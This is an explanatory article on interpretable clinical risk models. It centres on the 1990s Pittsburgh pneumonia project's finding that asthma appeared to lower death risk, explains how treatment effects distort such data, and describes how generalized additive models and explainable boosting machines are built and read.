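# Readable clinical risk models and the dangerous rules they exposed before use on patients

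## The pneumonia study of the 1990s and the asthma rule

A clinical risk model estimates a patient's probability of an outcome, such as death or readmission to hospital, from recorded features such as age, blood pressure and past illnesses. With some models, a doctor can work out the estimate on paper by adding up points and looking up the total in a table. Others are computer programs that machine-learning methods fit to the records of thousands of past patients. Doctors use the estimates to help decide who needs a hospital bed and who can safely go home, so errors in a model can lead to mistakes in care.

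A model can fit past records accurately and still give bad advice, because the records describe patients whom doctors were already treating. The best-known example comes from a University of Pittsburgh project in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One of the project's programs learned that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others. This was true of the patients in the data, but using it to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous. The researchers noticed the rule because they could read it. One of them later said that it led the team to keep their most accurate model, which nobody could read, away from patients.

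### The project and its data

The Cost-Effective Health-Care project brought together clinical researchers from the Pneumonia Patient Outcomes Research Team (PORT) and machine-learning researchers from Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. It aimed to identify patients with community-acquired pneumonia (pneumonia caught outside hospital) who could safely recover at home with antibiotics, so that only high-risk patients would be admitted (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*). The main motive was cost. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) reports that pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, at a cost of over 3 billion dollars, and adds that patients with mild disease would be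 more comfortable at home.

The team used a commercial database from MediQual, a company that had collected records from 78 hospitals in 23 states, mainly to compare the hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how sick their patients were. The records covered patients who left hospital between July 1987 and December 1988. They included 14,199 adults with community-acquired pneumonia, after the team excluded people with HIV and people who had been in hospital during the previous week. Of these patients, 1,542 (10.86%) died in hospital. Clinical experts picked 46 features from more than 250 (Ambrosino and colleagues count 47), including age, sex, heart rate, blood tests, chest X-ray findings and existing illnesses. One feature recorded whether the patient had asthma. The team fitted its models to a random 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

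All of these patients were in hospital, which is a problem for a model meant to help decide who can be treated at home. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that a model fitted to such data predicts the risk of dying as an inpatient, and that using it for admissions means assuming that low-risk inpatients would do no worse at home. Cooper and colleagues stated the same assumption in 1997. They thought the ideal trial would send patients home or to hospital at random, but rejected it as unethical because some very sick people would be sent home. They instead proposed randomizing the doctors, giving only some of them the model's predictions, and comparing how the two groups' patients fared.

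### How the rule came to light

The team fitted eight kinds of model to the same patients. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method in medicine, gives each feature a weight and adds the weights to estimate risk. A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights. The network that Cooper and colleagues tested in 1997 had about 600 weights. Another model, RL (Rule Learner), searches for rules of the form "if the patient has these features, predict this outcome".

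RL starts from general conditions and makes them more specific. It keeps a rule if its predictions on the training patients are right often enough and it covers at least one patient that earlier rules don't. The team ran it at four levels of strictness and pooled the results into 738 rules. One rule predicted survival for a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. Another predicted death for a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60. A companion program then chose 90 to 427 of these rules, which voted on each patient, with stronger rules counting for more. Patients not covered by any rule went into the high-risk group by default.

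The companion program's choices depended on how heavily the researchers penalized a missed death. When they counted a missed death and a needless admission as equally bad, the rules classified 98.9% of the test patients as low risk. This was correct for nearly 90% of all patients, but the low-risk group included 422 of the 451 patients who died. When they counted a missed death as 30 times worse than a needless admission, the rules classified 34.9% of patients as low risk, and 15 of those 1,521 patients died. This is about the 1% death rate that the project's doctors thought a usable model would have to reach.

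A set of rules like this is a glass-box model, meaning a person can follow its whole calculation by reading it, with no separate method to explain it. Reading 200 rules takes patience, but each is a sentence, and anyone can delete one without changing the others. Logistic regression is also a glass-box model, because its weights can be read. A black-box model, such as a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, is one whose calculation people cannot follow by reading it. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues praised neural networks as effective and easy to apply, but wrote that it was difficult "to inspect a trained network to see what it has learned", or to modify one to add medical knowledge that the data lack.

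*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Rich Caruana had worked on the project as a young computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and was by then at Microsoft Research. The paper reports that, on one of the pneumonia datasets, the rule learner produced the rule that a patient with asthma has a lower risk. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), the summary of a conference talk, adds that the rule turned up one night and the team asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors said the pattern was probably real. They regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals treated these patients quickly and aggressively, and this care brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients.

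The asthma rule is therefore a flawed rule, meaning a learned pattern that fits the data but would lead to bad decisions if the model guided care. A model that learned it would favour sending people with asthma home, where they would not get the treatment that had kept their death rate down.

### Why the team held the neural network back

By the account that Caruana and colleagues gave in 2015, the project's most accurate models were neural networks. The measure of accuracy in that account is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Suppose someone picks at random one patient who died and one who survived. The AUC is the chance that the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. (The same definition serves for any other outcome.)

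Caruana and colleagues report that the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, and a lead of about 0.02 on the 14,199 hospital patients. Retellings present the larger gap as the accuracy the team gave up for safety, but that interpretation needs some caution.

*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports results that match those two figures, although the patients and the predicted outcome were different. The data came from PORT's own study of 2,287 people in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax between 1991 and 1994, some of whom had stayed at home. A "dire outcome" meant death within 30 days, admission to intensive care for reasons such as respiratory failure or shock, or a severe complication. The best network scored 0.863. It was a multitask network, also trained to predict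 things that become known only afterwards, such as the length and cost of the hospital stay, which helped it grade how sick each patient was.

Logistic regression scored 0.774 on the same test patients, which was poor even for that method. It had scored 0.829 when fitted to 800 patients, but its score dropped when the researchers used all 1,601 training patients. Cooper and colleagues suspected that their way of choosing its variables might be to blame. The rule learner, whose rules people could read, scored 0.851. On these data, the network led logistic regression by about 0.09 but led the rule learner, its best readable competitor, by only about 0.01, a difference the researchers did not find statistically significant.

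The published evidence that the neural network outperformed logistic regression is thinner for the hospital patients. The table that Caruana and colleagues cite for the gap of 0.02 gives logistic regression an AUC of 0.843 but has no entry for a neural network. The 1997 evaluation reports no AUCs. It ranked the test patients by each model's predicted risk and counted the deaths among those ranked safest. The eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Among the safest 30% of patients, each model's error rate was below 1.5%, or fewer than 20 deaths in about 1,300 people. The evaluation estimated that showing a reliable difference between logistic regression and the other models would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients.

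The network was probably a little better than the readable models, and possibly no better on the question the doctors cared about. One goal of the project was a clinical trial of machine learning for admission decisions, and according to Caruana and colleagues the network was a strong candidate for it. But the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, and the researchers reasoned that the network had surely found it too, because it learned from the same patients and the same asthma entry.

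The researchers did not think the asthma rule alone disqualified the network, because they knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining it without the asthma patients. But they worried that the network, which was more accurate than the rule learner, might well have picked up other dangerous patterns that the rule learner had missed. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If doctors also treat pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and advised sending pregnant women home. Nobody could find such a pattern by inspecting the network. Test scores would not reveal it either, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so learning the pattern would raise the network's score.

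The team therefore went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression, and accepted a lower AUC. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the error was in a single weight, which the researchers could change by hand.

Nobody ever showed that the network had learned the asthma rule, let alone a worse one, and the team did not hide this gap in its argument. It held the network back as a precaution against flaws it had good reason to suspect but no practical way to look for. This sacrificed little accuracy because the models performed similarly. A team whose black-box model was far more accurate than any readable one would face a much harder choice, since holding it back would mean missed diagnoses or wasted beds.

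The asthma rule is not known to have harmed any patient, because people recognized the danger in time and the team never used the network on patients. The story is sometimes mistaken for an account of a medical accident.

A readable model from Michael Fine, a Pittsburgh physician who was also on the project, did reach doctors. A June 1997 news report, *When should you admit?*, described his new tool for judging pneumonia patients' risk of death. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 2005 that Fine's index used 20 features and was based on logistic regression. They also cited a controlled trial with 1,743 patients, in which giving doctors the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without adverse effects on the patients' well-being. Fine's model may be the logistic regression that Caruana's accounts refer to without naming it.

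### What three of the project's papers record

The project's papers of 1995, 1997 and 2005 do not contain the asthma rule or mention a decision to hold back the neural network. Ambrosino and colleagues list asthma among their features and print two sample rules, about age and blood pressure. The 1997 evaluation repeats those two as examples from its 738 rules. It also includes a general criticism of black-box methods that refers to no particular patient group, and this is the closest any of the three papers comes to the later story.

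The 2005 paper, if anything, suggests the opposite. In it, Cooper, Caruana and colleagues estimated what a hospital system could save by using the multitask network. The network would have admitted 42.6% of the test patients, while doctors had admitted 59.2%. They estimated that the savings across the country's emergency departments would be about $1.5 billion a year at 1994 prices. Of the 394 patients the network would have sent home, 5 had a dire outcome (1.3%), compared with 5 of the 280 whom doctors sent home (1.8%). But 132 of those 394 had been treated in hospital, and the calculation assumes that they would have done equally well at home.

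The asthma rule calls this assumption into question. The authors defended it by noting that it concerned only patients at very low predicted risk and that the network took many other features into account. Neither point would protect a patient whose predicted risk is low because of the hospital's own care. The authors did call their results preliminary, asked for an experimental study before any use, and noted that the network needed data not yet readily available in electronic records. This caution is consistent with the team's refusal to try an earlier network on patients, but the 2005 paper gives no hint of that refusal.

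In the same paper, asthma is not among the 22 features used in the rule learner's final set of 35 rules on the PORT data, or among the 102 features in the logistic regression. The rule therefore most likely came from the 14,199 hospital patients. Caruana and colleagues fitted a modern readable model to the same patients, with the same division into training and test sets, and it also linked asthma to a lower risk of death, so the evidence for the pattern in those patients does not depend on anyone's memory.

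The reasons behind the decision rest on memory, and accounts of them vary. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues stated as fact that patients with asthma usually went straight to the intensive care unit. In the conference summary of February 2017, the doctors say only that most of them were probably admitted at once, "or possibly even to the ICU", and the summary adds a second explanation, that people with asthma watch their breathing closely and seek help sooner. In *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, the slides of a talk that August, Caruana (2017) says they were "often" in intensive care and repeats the point about seeking help early. The examples of other suspicious patterns the modern model found also differ, with chronic lung disease in the 2015 paper and heart disease in the talks. The North Carolina Medical Journal's introduction to an interview with Caruana, rather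 than Caruana himself, credits the asthma finding to "other similar models" and earlier research, as though it had come from outside his project.

Most of these differences are minor. The one about intensive care matters more because it concerns why patients with asthma died less often than the others. Every patient in the hospital data had been admitted, so admission alone cannot explain the lower death rate among those with asthma. From their knowledge of practice, the doctors suggested more intensive treatment and earlier arrival as explanations, but they did not count how many patients with asthma had been treated more intensively or had arrived earlier.

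## How effective treatment makes high-risk patients look safe

The Pittsburgh doctors attributed the asthma rule to the care that patients with asthma received. Their explanation can be written as a short formula for how effective treatment must be to make a dangerous condition look protective.

### Observed risk is a mixture

Suppose hospitals give pneumonia patients either ordinary or intensive care. Take a group of patients who look alike in the records, such as those with asthma. Let *s* be the share of the group who had intensive care, *a* the death rate among them, and *b* the death rate among those who had ordinary care. The death rate in the records is then:

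observed risk = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

This is true of any group, because it only counts the deaths in two parts and adds them up. To treat *a* and *b* as the results each kind of care would have for the whole group, we must also assume that doctors did not choose its sicker members for intensive care. In practice they do, which makes intensive care look worse than it is. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that doctors don't choose this way.

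| Group | Death rate, ordinary care | Death rate, intensive care | Share given intensive care | Observed death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 30% | 6% | 95% | 7.2% |
| No asthma | 12% | 8% | 25% | 11% |

The recorded death rate for patients with asthma is 7.2%, which is 95% of 6% (5.7%) plus 5% of 30% (1.5%). For the others, it is 2% plus 9%, or 11%. Patients with asthma therefore die less often in the records, although under ordinary care they are two and a half times as likely to die as the others. The treatment effect in the data is this reduction in recorded risk due to the care that high-risk patients received. A model that does not include the treatment as a feature learns the recorded death rates in the last column of the table.

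Suppose a hospital uses this model for admissions and sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%. The patients with asthma go home, and the others get the beds. If care at home is no better than ordinary hospital care, 300 of every 1,000 patients with asthma die instead of 72. The beds also go to the patients who benefit less, since moving 1,000 patients from ordinary to intensive care saves 240 lives if they have asthma and 40 if they don't.

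High-risk patients look safer than others only if their treatment is both widespread and very effective. In the example, this happens to patients with asthma once more than 79% of them get intensive care, and their death rate falls below the 10% threshold at about 83%. If intensive care cut their death rate only to 12%, they would not look safer even if all of them received it. Treating fewer patients still hides part of the danger. With half of the asthma group in intensive care, the observed death rate would be 18%. A doctor reading the model would see that asthma raises risk, as expected, and would have little reason to suspect that the death rate under ordinary care was 30%.

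Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, fitted a modern readable model to the same hospital records. They found that a history of asthma lowered the odds of death (the number of deaths per survivor) by 20% after adjusting for the other features, a weaker real pattern than the 37% reduction in the invented example. For a patient with the average risk of 10.86%, a 20% reduction in the odds would lower the risk to about 8.9%. Lengerich and colleagues treat observed risk as a combination of underlying risk and the effects of care, including unrecorded factors such as how urgent the patient and doctor feel the case is. They also simulated how treatment that starts at a fixed threshold distorts a risk curve.

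### Why test scores miss the flaw

Researchers usually test a risk model on patients they kept out of its training, as the Pittsburgh team did with 4,352 of its patients. This can show that a model has memorized quirks of the training data. It cannot expose the problem with the asthma rule, because a random split puts patients from the same hospitals, treated the same way, in both groups. In the example, the test patients with asthma also die at a rate of 7.2%.

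The flawed model even scores better on the test. Suppose one model gives every patient with asthma a risk of 7.2% and another gives them 30%, which is their true risk under ordinary care. A common measure of error averages the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival). On the patients with asthma, the first model has an error of 0.067 and the second 0.119. The flawed model also has the higher AUC. If one patient in ten has asthma, a model that ranks the asthma group as lower risk scores 0.518, while one that ranks it as higher risk scores 0.482, which is worse than guessing. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a set of slides by Caruana, makes the general point that models are rewarded with high test-set accuracy for learning such patterns.

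Testing the model at a hospital that treats asthma differently could expose the flaw, but testing it on more patients from the same hospital, or at another hospital that treats asthma the same way, would not. If a hospital gave intensive care to only 30% of its patients with asthma, 22.8% of them would die, far more than the predicted 7.2%. The share *s* depends on how doctors work, so it can change from place to place or from year to year while the disease stays the same.

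It can also change because doctors use the model. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) describes this as the "prediction paradox", in which predictions that guide treatment change medical practice and can therefore make predictions based on the old practice wrong. In the example, the model's prediction for asthma fails as soon as the hospital acts on it, and the first evidence of the failure is extra deaths. If the hospital refitted the model to the new records, including those of the patients at home, asthma would appear dangerous again. Doctors would go back to intensive care, and asthma would again appear safe after the next refit.

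### Care that the data never included

The formula covers two kinds of hospital care, but an admission decision also involves care at home. The formula can be extended by multiplying the share of patients who had each kind of care by their death rate and adding the results. None of the 14,199 Pittsburgh patients were treated at home, so the death rate they would have had at home drops out of the sum. No method can recover it from these records alone, however accurate or readable the model. The team had to fill this gap with its assumption about low-risk inpatients.

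The timing of the measurements adds a smaller problem. Doctors decide on admission soon after the patient arrives, but as Cooper and colleagues explain in the 1997 paper, the database kept the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues note that an emergency doctor typically has these kinds of information, but the recorded value could still come from the second day, after treatment had begun. Fast treatment might have limited the fall in one patient's oxygen level, while another patient's record might include a decline that happened after the admission decision. The features may therefore already reflect some of the effect of care. The outcome data are also incomplete, because the database counted patients as alive if they went home or moved to another hospital, whatever happened to them next.

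The PORT study's data partly fixed this problem because they included patients treated at home. The broader outcome that the team predicted from these data in 2005 also helped. Of the 79 dire outcomes among the test patients, Cooper and colleagues attribute 27 to admission to intensive care alone, without a death or a severe complication. Counting these cases keeps patients who were saved by intensive care from being recorded as safe. This would not help with patients admitted to intensive care as a precaution, because their admission did not count as a dire outcome.

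In 1997 the team planned to use these data to predict outcomes separately for treatment at home and in hospital. The network it favoured in 2005 instead gave each patient a single risk of a dire outcome. It used the place of treatment only as one of the extra things it learned to predict during training.

### When the asthma rule is correct

An insurer might want to forecast how many of its members will die of pneumonia next year. In the example, if 1,000 members with asthma catch it and hospitals treat them as before, the insurer should expect 72 deaths. A model "corrected" to 30% would forecast 300. In his slides, Caruana likewise calls the real pneumonia model correct for actuarial use (insurers' forecasting) but in need of repair before it guides treatment. MediQual would also want the uncorrected figure to compare hospitals. A hospital where 20% of patients with asthma die is doing badly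 if the usual rate is 7.2%, but it would look good against a benchmark of 30%.

Deciding whether to admit a patient requires estimating the patient's risk both in the hospital and at home. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) attributes the mistake to the choice of what to predict. There is no reason to doubt the death counts, but the quantity of interest was the risk of death if all patients received care of the same quality. According to *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023), the model predicts what happens under usual care, while its users want to know what would happen if they sent the patient home instead.

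The second account fits the admission decision better, because "the same care for everyone" doesn't specify which care. In the example, patients with asthma are at much higher risk if everyone gets ordinary care (30% against 12%) but at slightly lower risk if everyone gets intensive care (6% against 8%). A hospital therefore has to name the care options it is choosing between before anyone can tell which group is at higher risk.

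*The risks of risk assessment* considers a possible defence of the ordinary model, that patients whose risk is high even under current care should get more care. This works in the paper's example. Giving intensive care to everyone who now goes without it would cut the death rate by 3 percentage points among patients without asthma and by only 1.2 points among those with it, so the model correctly directs extra care to the first group. But the defence holds only if extra care can help the high-risk patients, which an observed death rate cannot show. And the Pittsburgh project wanted to find patients who could do without a hospital bed, and using the model to take care away is dangerous for patients who look safe because of that care.

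### Other explanations for the asthma pattern

Everything so far assumes that the doctors were right about why patients with asthma died less often. Other causes could produce the same pattern, with different implications for admissions.

People with asthma may seek help sooner, as Caruana has suggested. Their pneumonia would then be less advanced when they reached hospital, and their risk would be lower under any kind of care. If this fully explained the rule, many of them might do well at home, and the rule would mislead doctors mainly about patients with asthma who came late. The vital signs and blood tests in the model should account for part of the difference in how advanced the pneumonia is, but probably not all of it.

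The way patients entered the data could also explain the lower death rate among those with asthma. Doctors may have admitted people with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild. Suppose asthma has no effect on survival, and half of all pneumonia cases are mild, with a 2% death rate, while the other half are severe, with a 20% death rate. If hospitals admit every severe case and every mild case with asthma, but only a quarter of the other mild cases, 11% of the inpatients with asthma die, against 16.4% of the others. The team also kept only patients whose principal diagnosis code was pneumonia, which may have left out people admitted mainly for a severe asthma attack, with pneumonia as a secondary diagnosis.

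Recording practices may also have made asthma look safer. Cooper and colleagues note in the 1997 paper that the database stored "no asthma" and "asthma not mentioned" as the same value. A patient who arrives unconscious and soon dies may never give a medical history. If 120 of 1,000 patients with asthma died and the records missed the asthma in half of those deaths but in none of the survivors, the recorded death rate would be 6.4% instead of 12%. The features also overlap, because one of them is the number of chronic conditions a patient has, and asthma is among the ten it counts. A model that adds up separate contributions can therefore assign some of asthma's effect to that count, so the number it attaches to asthma is not the full difference between similar patients with and without it. Caruana and colleagues warned in 2015 that adding or removing features can change the contributions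 of those that remain.

Chance matters most in small groups. If the true death rate were 11%, a group of 200 patients would have about 22 deaths, give or take 4 or 5, so 14 deaths (7%) would not be very surprising. In a group of 1,000, 72 deaths instead of 110 would be very hard to explain by chance. Lengerich and colleagues found that the lower odds of death with asthma and other chronic conditions did not depend on the type of model or the fitting method. A quirk of one algorithm is therefore an unlikely explanation, but errors in the records could still be responsible, because every model learned from the same records.

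Treatment is the favoured explanation for the asthma rule, but Caruana and colleagues gave no figures to support it in 2015. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a paper on correcting models by hand, says only that earlier and more intensive care could explain the pattern. Lengerich and colleagues did compare dips in risk with treatment records, but for two blood tests in newer intensive care data, not for asthma.

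A direct test would compare patients with and without asthma on how soon they arrived, how sick they were on arrival and what care they received. The PORT data included much of the information needed, such as asthma, intensive care and the reason for it, and the days since the patient first saw a doctor. But few patients died. There were 34 deaths among the 686 test patients, which suggests a little over 110 among all 2,287. If one patient in ten had asthma and died at the average rate, about 11 of those deaths would be among patients with asthma.

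## How a generalized additive model is built and read

The Pittsburgh team spotted the asthma rule because the rule learner printed its rules as sentences. A generalized additive model (GAM) is also a glass-box model, but people read it as a set of graphs, with one curve for each feature. The model estimates a patient's risk by adding up the heights of the curves at that patient's values and converting the total to a probability. In practice a computer does the adding, but a person could check it with a calculator.

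The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced generalized additive models in the 1980s. Caruana and his colleagues later used machine learning to fit the models' curves. The best-known version of their method is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), part of Microsoft's open-source InterpretML package.

### The equations

A GAM with *p* features has the form:

g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

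Here *y* is the outcome, 1 for a death and 0 for survival, so its expected value E[*y*] is the probability of death. The baseline β₀ is the same for every patient. Each *f* is a shape function, a learned curve that gives the contribution of each value of one feature.

The link function g converts the probability to a scale on which contributions can be added. Probabilities can't simply be added, because a patient whose risk is already 95% cannot gain another 10 percentage points. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual choice is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the probability. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. A value of 0 means a risk of 50%, −1 means 27%, −2 means 12% and −3 means about 5%. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)) converts the total back to a probability.

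A GAM cannot represent a feature whose effect depends on another feature. If a high fever were more dangerous in old patients than in young ones, separate curves for age and temperature would miss it. A GA2M therefore adds a limited number of terms for pairs of features:

g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

A heat map can show each pair term, with a colour for the contribution of every combination of the two values.

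### How an EBM learns its curves

The training algorithm first sorts each feature's values into bins. Age might get one bin per year, while a blood test with thousands of distinct values might get a few hundred bins. Every patient in a bin receives the same contribution, so the finished curve is a lookup table drawn as a line with steps. All the bins start at zero, and the model initially predicts the average risk for everyone, 10.86% in the pneumonia data.

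The algorithm then compares these predictions with what happened. A patient who died has an error of 1 − 0.11 = 0.89, and one who survived has an error of −0.11. The algorithm takes one feature, such as age, and fits a small decision tree that uses the errors to split the patients into a few age ranges. It raises the age curve in ranges where more patients died than the model predicted and lowers it where fewer died. It applies only a small fraction of each correction, called the learning rate, often about 0.01. Then it recalculates the predictions and moves on to the next feature. It cycles through the features many times, usually until predictions for patients outside the training sample stop improving. Because each tree uses a single feature, all the trees for age add up to one curve for age.

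The rotation matters when features overlap. Suppose two blood tests carry the same information and should together add 1.0 to the log-odds, and the learning rate is 0.1. Training assigns 0.1 to the first test, then a tenth of the remaining 0.9, or 0.09, to the second, then another 0.081 to the first. By the end, the first test has about 0.53 and the second about 0.47. With a learning rate of 1, the first test would get the whole effect and the second would look irrelevant.

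In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2021), Chang, Tan and colleagues built a greedy variant of the EBM that, instead of rotating through the features, always grows its next tree on whichever feature reduces the error most. Such an algorithm tends to put most of the weight on a few strong features and little or none on weaker features whose signal overlaps with theirs. In the pneumonia data, a greedy algorithm could move part of the asthma effect into the count of chronic conditions, which overlaps with asthma, and leave a nearly flat asthma graph that would not alarm a doctor. Rotation makes this less likely, but it splits a joint effect over several graphs, so each graph understates it.

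The algorithm steadies the curves by repeating the training on different random samples of the patients and averaging the results, a method called bagging. Caruana and colleagues used 100 rounds for the pneumonia model. The spread between rounds provides error bars, which tend to be wide where there are few patients. The group drew them at one standard deviation rather than the narrower standard error because bagging is known to underestimate the uncertainty of a complex model's predictions.

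After fitting the single-feature curves, the algorithm ranks every pair of features by how much a term for that pair would reduce the remaining error. With 46 features there are 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 possible pairs. Caruana and colleagues kept the top 10, a number they chose by testing on patients outside the training sample, so their pneumonia model had 56 terms to read.

Whether people can read the pair terms is disputed. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the heat maps learned by EBMs and similar methods have contours too irregular and local fluctuations too sharp for a practitioner to check against medical or other knowledge. His alternative restricts each pair term to a single lopsided hill or dip. On six benchmark datasets, it was about as accurate as an ordinary GAM and nearly as accurate as GA2Ms. His criticism applies to the heat maps, not to the single-feature curves, where the asthma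 rule would appear.

### Why each curve averages zero

As a last step, the algorithm shifts each curve up or down until its average over the training patients is zero, and adjusts the baseline to compensate. Without this step the heights of the curves would be arbitrary, because one could add 5 to the whole age curve and subtract 5 from the whole temperature curve without changing any prediction. After centring, a curve value above zero raises a patient's risk relative to the baseline and a value below zero lowers it.

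Centring also lets people delete a term without disturbing the rest of the model. Suppose one patient in ten has asthma and the model subtracts 0.2 from their log-odds. It must then add about 0.02 for each of the other nine so that the term averages zero. Deleting the term therefore leaves the average log-odds unchanged. Caruana and colleagues write that removing a graph introduces no bias into the predictions. This is very nearly right for a term of this size, because the average predicted probability changes by less than 0.02 percentage points.

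Larger terms need more care because equal changes in log-odds do not produce equal changes in probability. With a baseline of −2.1, a term that adds 1 for half the patients and subtracts 1 for the other half gives an average risk of 14.6%. Deleting the term would lower the average to 10.9%, and someone would have to reset the baseline to restore it.

### One patient worked by hand

The average risk in the pneumonia data corresponds to log-odds of about −2.1. Suppose an 86-year-old arrives with a temperature above 41.5°C. In the model that Caruana and colleagues fitted, that age adds 0.35 to the log-odds and the fever adds 1.0 or more. The calculation below uses 1.0 for the fever and assumes that the patient's other features contribute nothing. The −0.2 for asthma is illustrative, because Caruana and colleagues show that term as a graph without a number.

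| Term | Contribution | Running total | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.1 | −2.1 | 10.9% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.75 | 14.8% |
| Fever above 41.5°C | +1.0 | −0.75 | 32.1% |
| Asthma | −0.2 | −0.95 | 27.9% |

Before the last row is added, the patient's risk is about 32%, and a history of asthma lowers it to about 28%. With one patient in ten having asthma, the score is −0.2 for patients with asthma and +0.02 for those without. This difference lowers the odds of death by 20%, which matches the size of the effect that Lengerich and colleagues found in the same hospital records.

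The same contribution changes the probability by different amounts for different patients. Asthma lowers this patient's predicted risk by about 4 percentage points, but that of a patient at the baseline by less than 2, from 10.9% to 9.1%. A high fever adds 14 points for a patient at the baseline and 17 for the 86-year-old. The same contribution always multiplies the odds by the same factor, which is about 2.7 for a contribution of 1.0.

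Caruana and colleagues suggest two ways of reading such a model. For a single patient, a doctor can sort the terms from the one that raises the risk most to the one that lowers it most. Here fever would come first, then age, and asthma would come last with a minus sign, which a doctor who knows the disease would probably question. To check the whole model, experts go through all the graphs, which share a vertical scale so that a tall curve always means a strong effect. The group also drew graphs for yes-or-no features such as asthma, partly because some users are less comfortable with numbers.

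The second kind of reading catches a flawed rule before any patient is at risk. It takes more work, although 56 graphs are fewer than the 90 to 427 rules that the Pittsburgh rule learner's companion program selected.

### Other models that add up contributions

Logistic regression is a GAM in which every shape function is a straight line, so an extra year of age adds the same amount at 30 as at 80. Straight lines are easy to read but often wrong. In the pneumonia data, risk is low for temperatures between 36°C and 40°C and higher on both sides, which a straight line cannot show. The Pittsburgh project's doctors worked around this by dividing each measurement into ranges by hand, with ten for age alone, and giving each range its own weight. When Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on those ranges instead of the raw values, its AUC fell by about 0.01, evidently because the ranges had lost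 some useful detail.

Spline GAMs, the traditional kind, use smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces, with a penalty for bending too much. Statisticians value them for their careful control over smoothness and better-founded error bars. But if the data contain a sudden jump, the curve will flatten it or spread it over neighbouring values. Jumps matter to an auditor because treatment that starts at a fixed threshold can produce them. Caruana and colleagues found that splines captured the main trends in the pneumonia data but missed detail that their GA2M had learned, and that the splines' accuracy was closer to that of logistic regression.

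A neural additive model uses a small neural network for each feature and adds up the outputs. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan, 2022) gives 6,401 parameters as typical for one of these networks, so a model of the 46 pneumonia features would have about 294,000. Such a model is readable despite its size because each network takes a single input, so a graph can show everything it does. The Pittsburgh network had only about 600 parameters, but nobody could read it because it mixed all the features together.

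Neural additive models can be unstable. When Radenovic and colleagues trained them repeatedly on the same data from different random starting points, the curves often diverged, especially where there were few data. Their own variant builds every curve from the same small set of learned shapes, which gives more stable curves and needs fewer parameters when there are many features. GAM algorithms with similar accuracy, including both of these and the EBM, can still draw different curves from the same data.

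### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Small comparisons usually favour EBMs. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) reproduces a table from the InterpretML documentation, with figures from the EBM's own developers. The EBM matches or beats XGBoost, a popular black-box method that builds many decision trees in sequence, on all three datasets in the table. On the only medical dataset, which covers heart disease, the AUC was 0.898 for the EBM, 0.895 for logistic regression and 0.851 for XGBoost. When Liyanage and Thayasivam trained an EBM on the heart data, they got 0.887. Differences this small are within the variation from one run to the next.

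A broader review by Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, gathered 143 papers that had tested both kinds of model on a total of 430 datasets. It also found neither consistently better on the common measures, including AUC, and GAMs held up particularly well on smaller datasets. Doohan, Kook and Burke call the loss of accuracy from using a GAM modest for many applications. Since the review covers published comparisons, it offers little evidence about black-box models released in 2026.

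For those, the best source is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard for models that predict from tables of data. The team kept 51 of the 1,053 datasets they examined. They worked with the developers of many of the models to choose sensible settings, then tried up to 200 random variations of those settings for each model. The leaderboard ranks models by Elo, the chess rating system. A model with a 400-point lead over another should beat it on about 91% of datasets. The scale is set by fixing a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) with default settings at 1,000.

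The figures below cover the 38 datasets that involve predicting a category, such as death or survival. They come from an October 2026 snapshot in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). This is a company's report on its own new model, but the rows here are for other developers' models. The last column is the gap between a model's error and the best model's error on each dataset, averaged across the datasets.

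| Model | Type | Elo | Average gap to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | Tabular foundation model | 1,929 | 4.1% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Tabular foundation model | 1,845 | 9.2% |
| LightGBM, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,416 | 19.3% |
| XGBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,365 | 20.1% |
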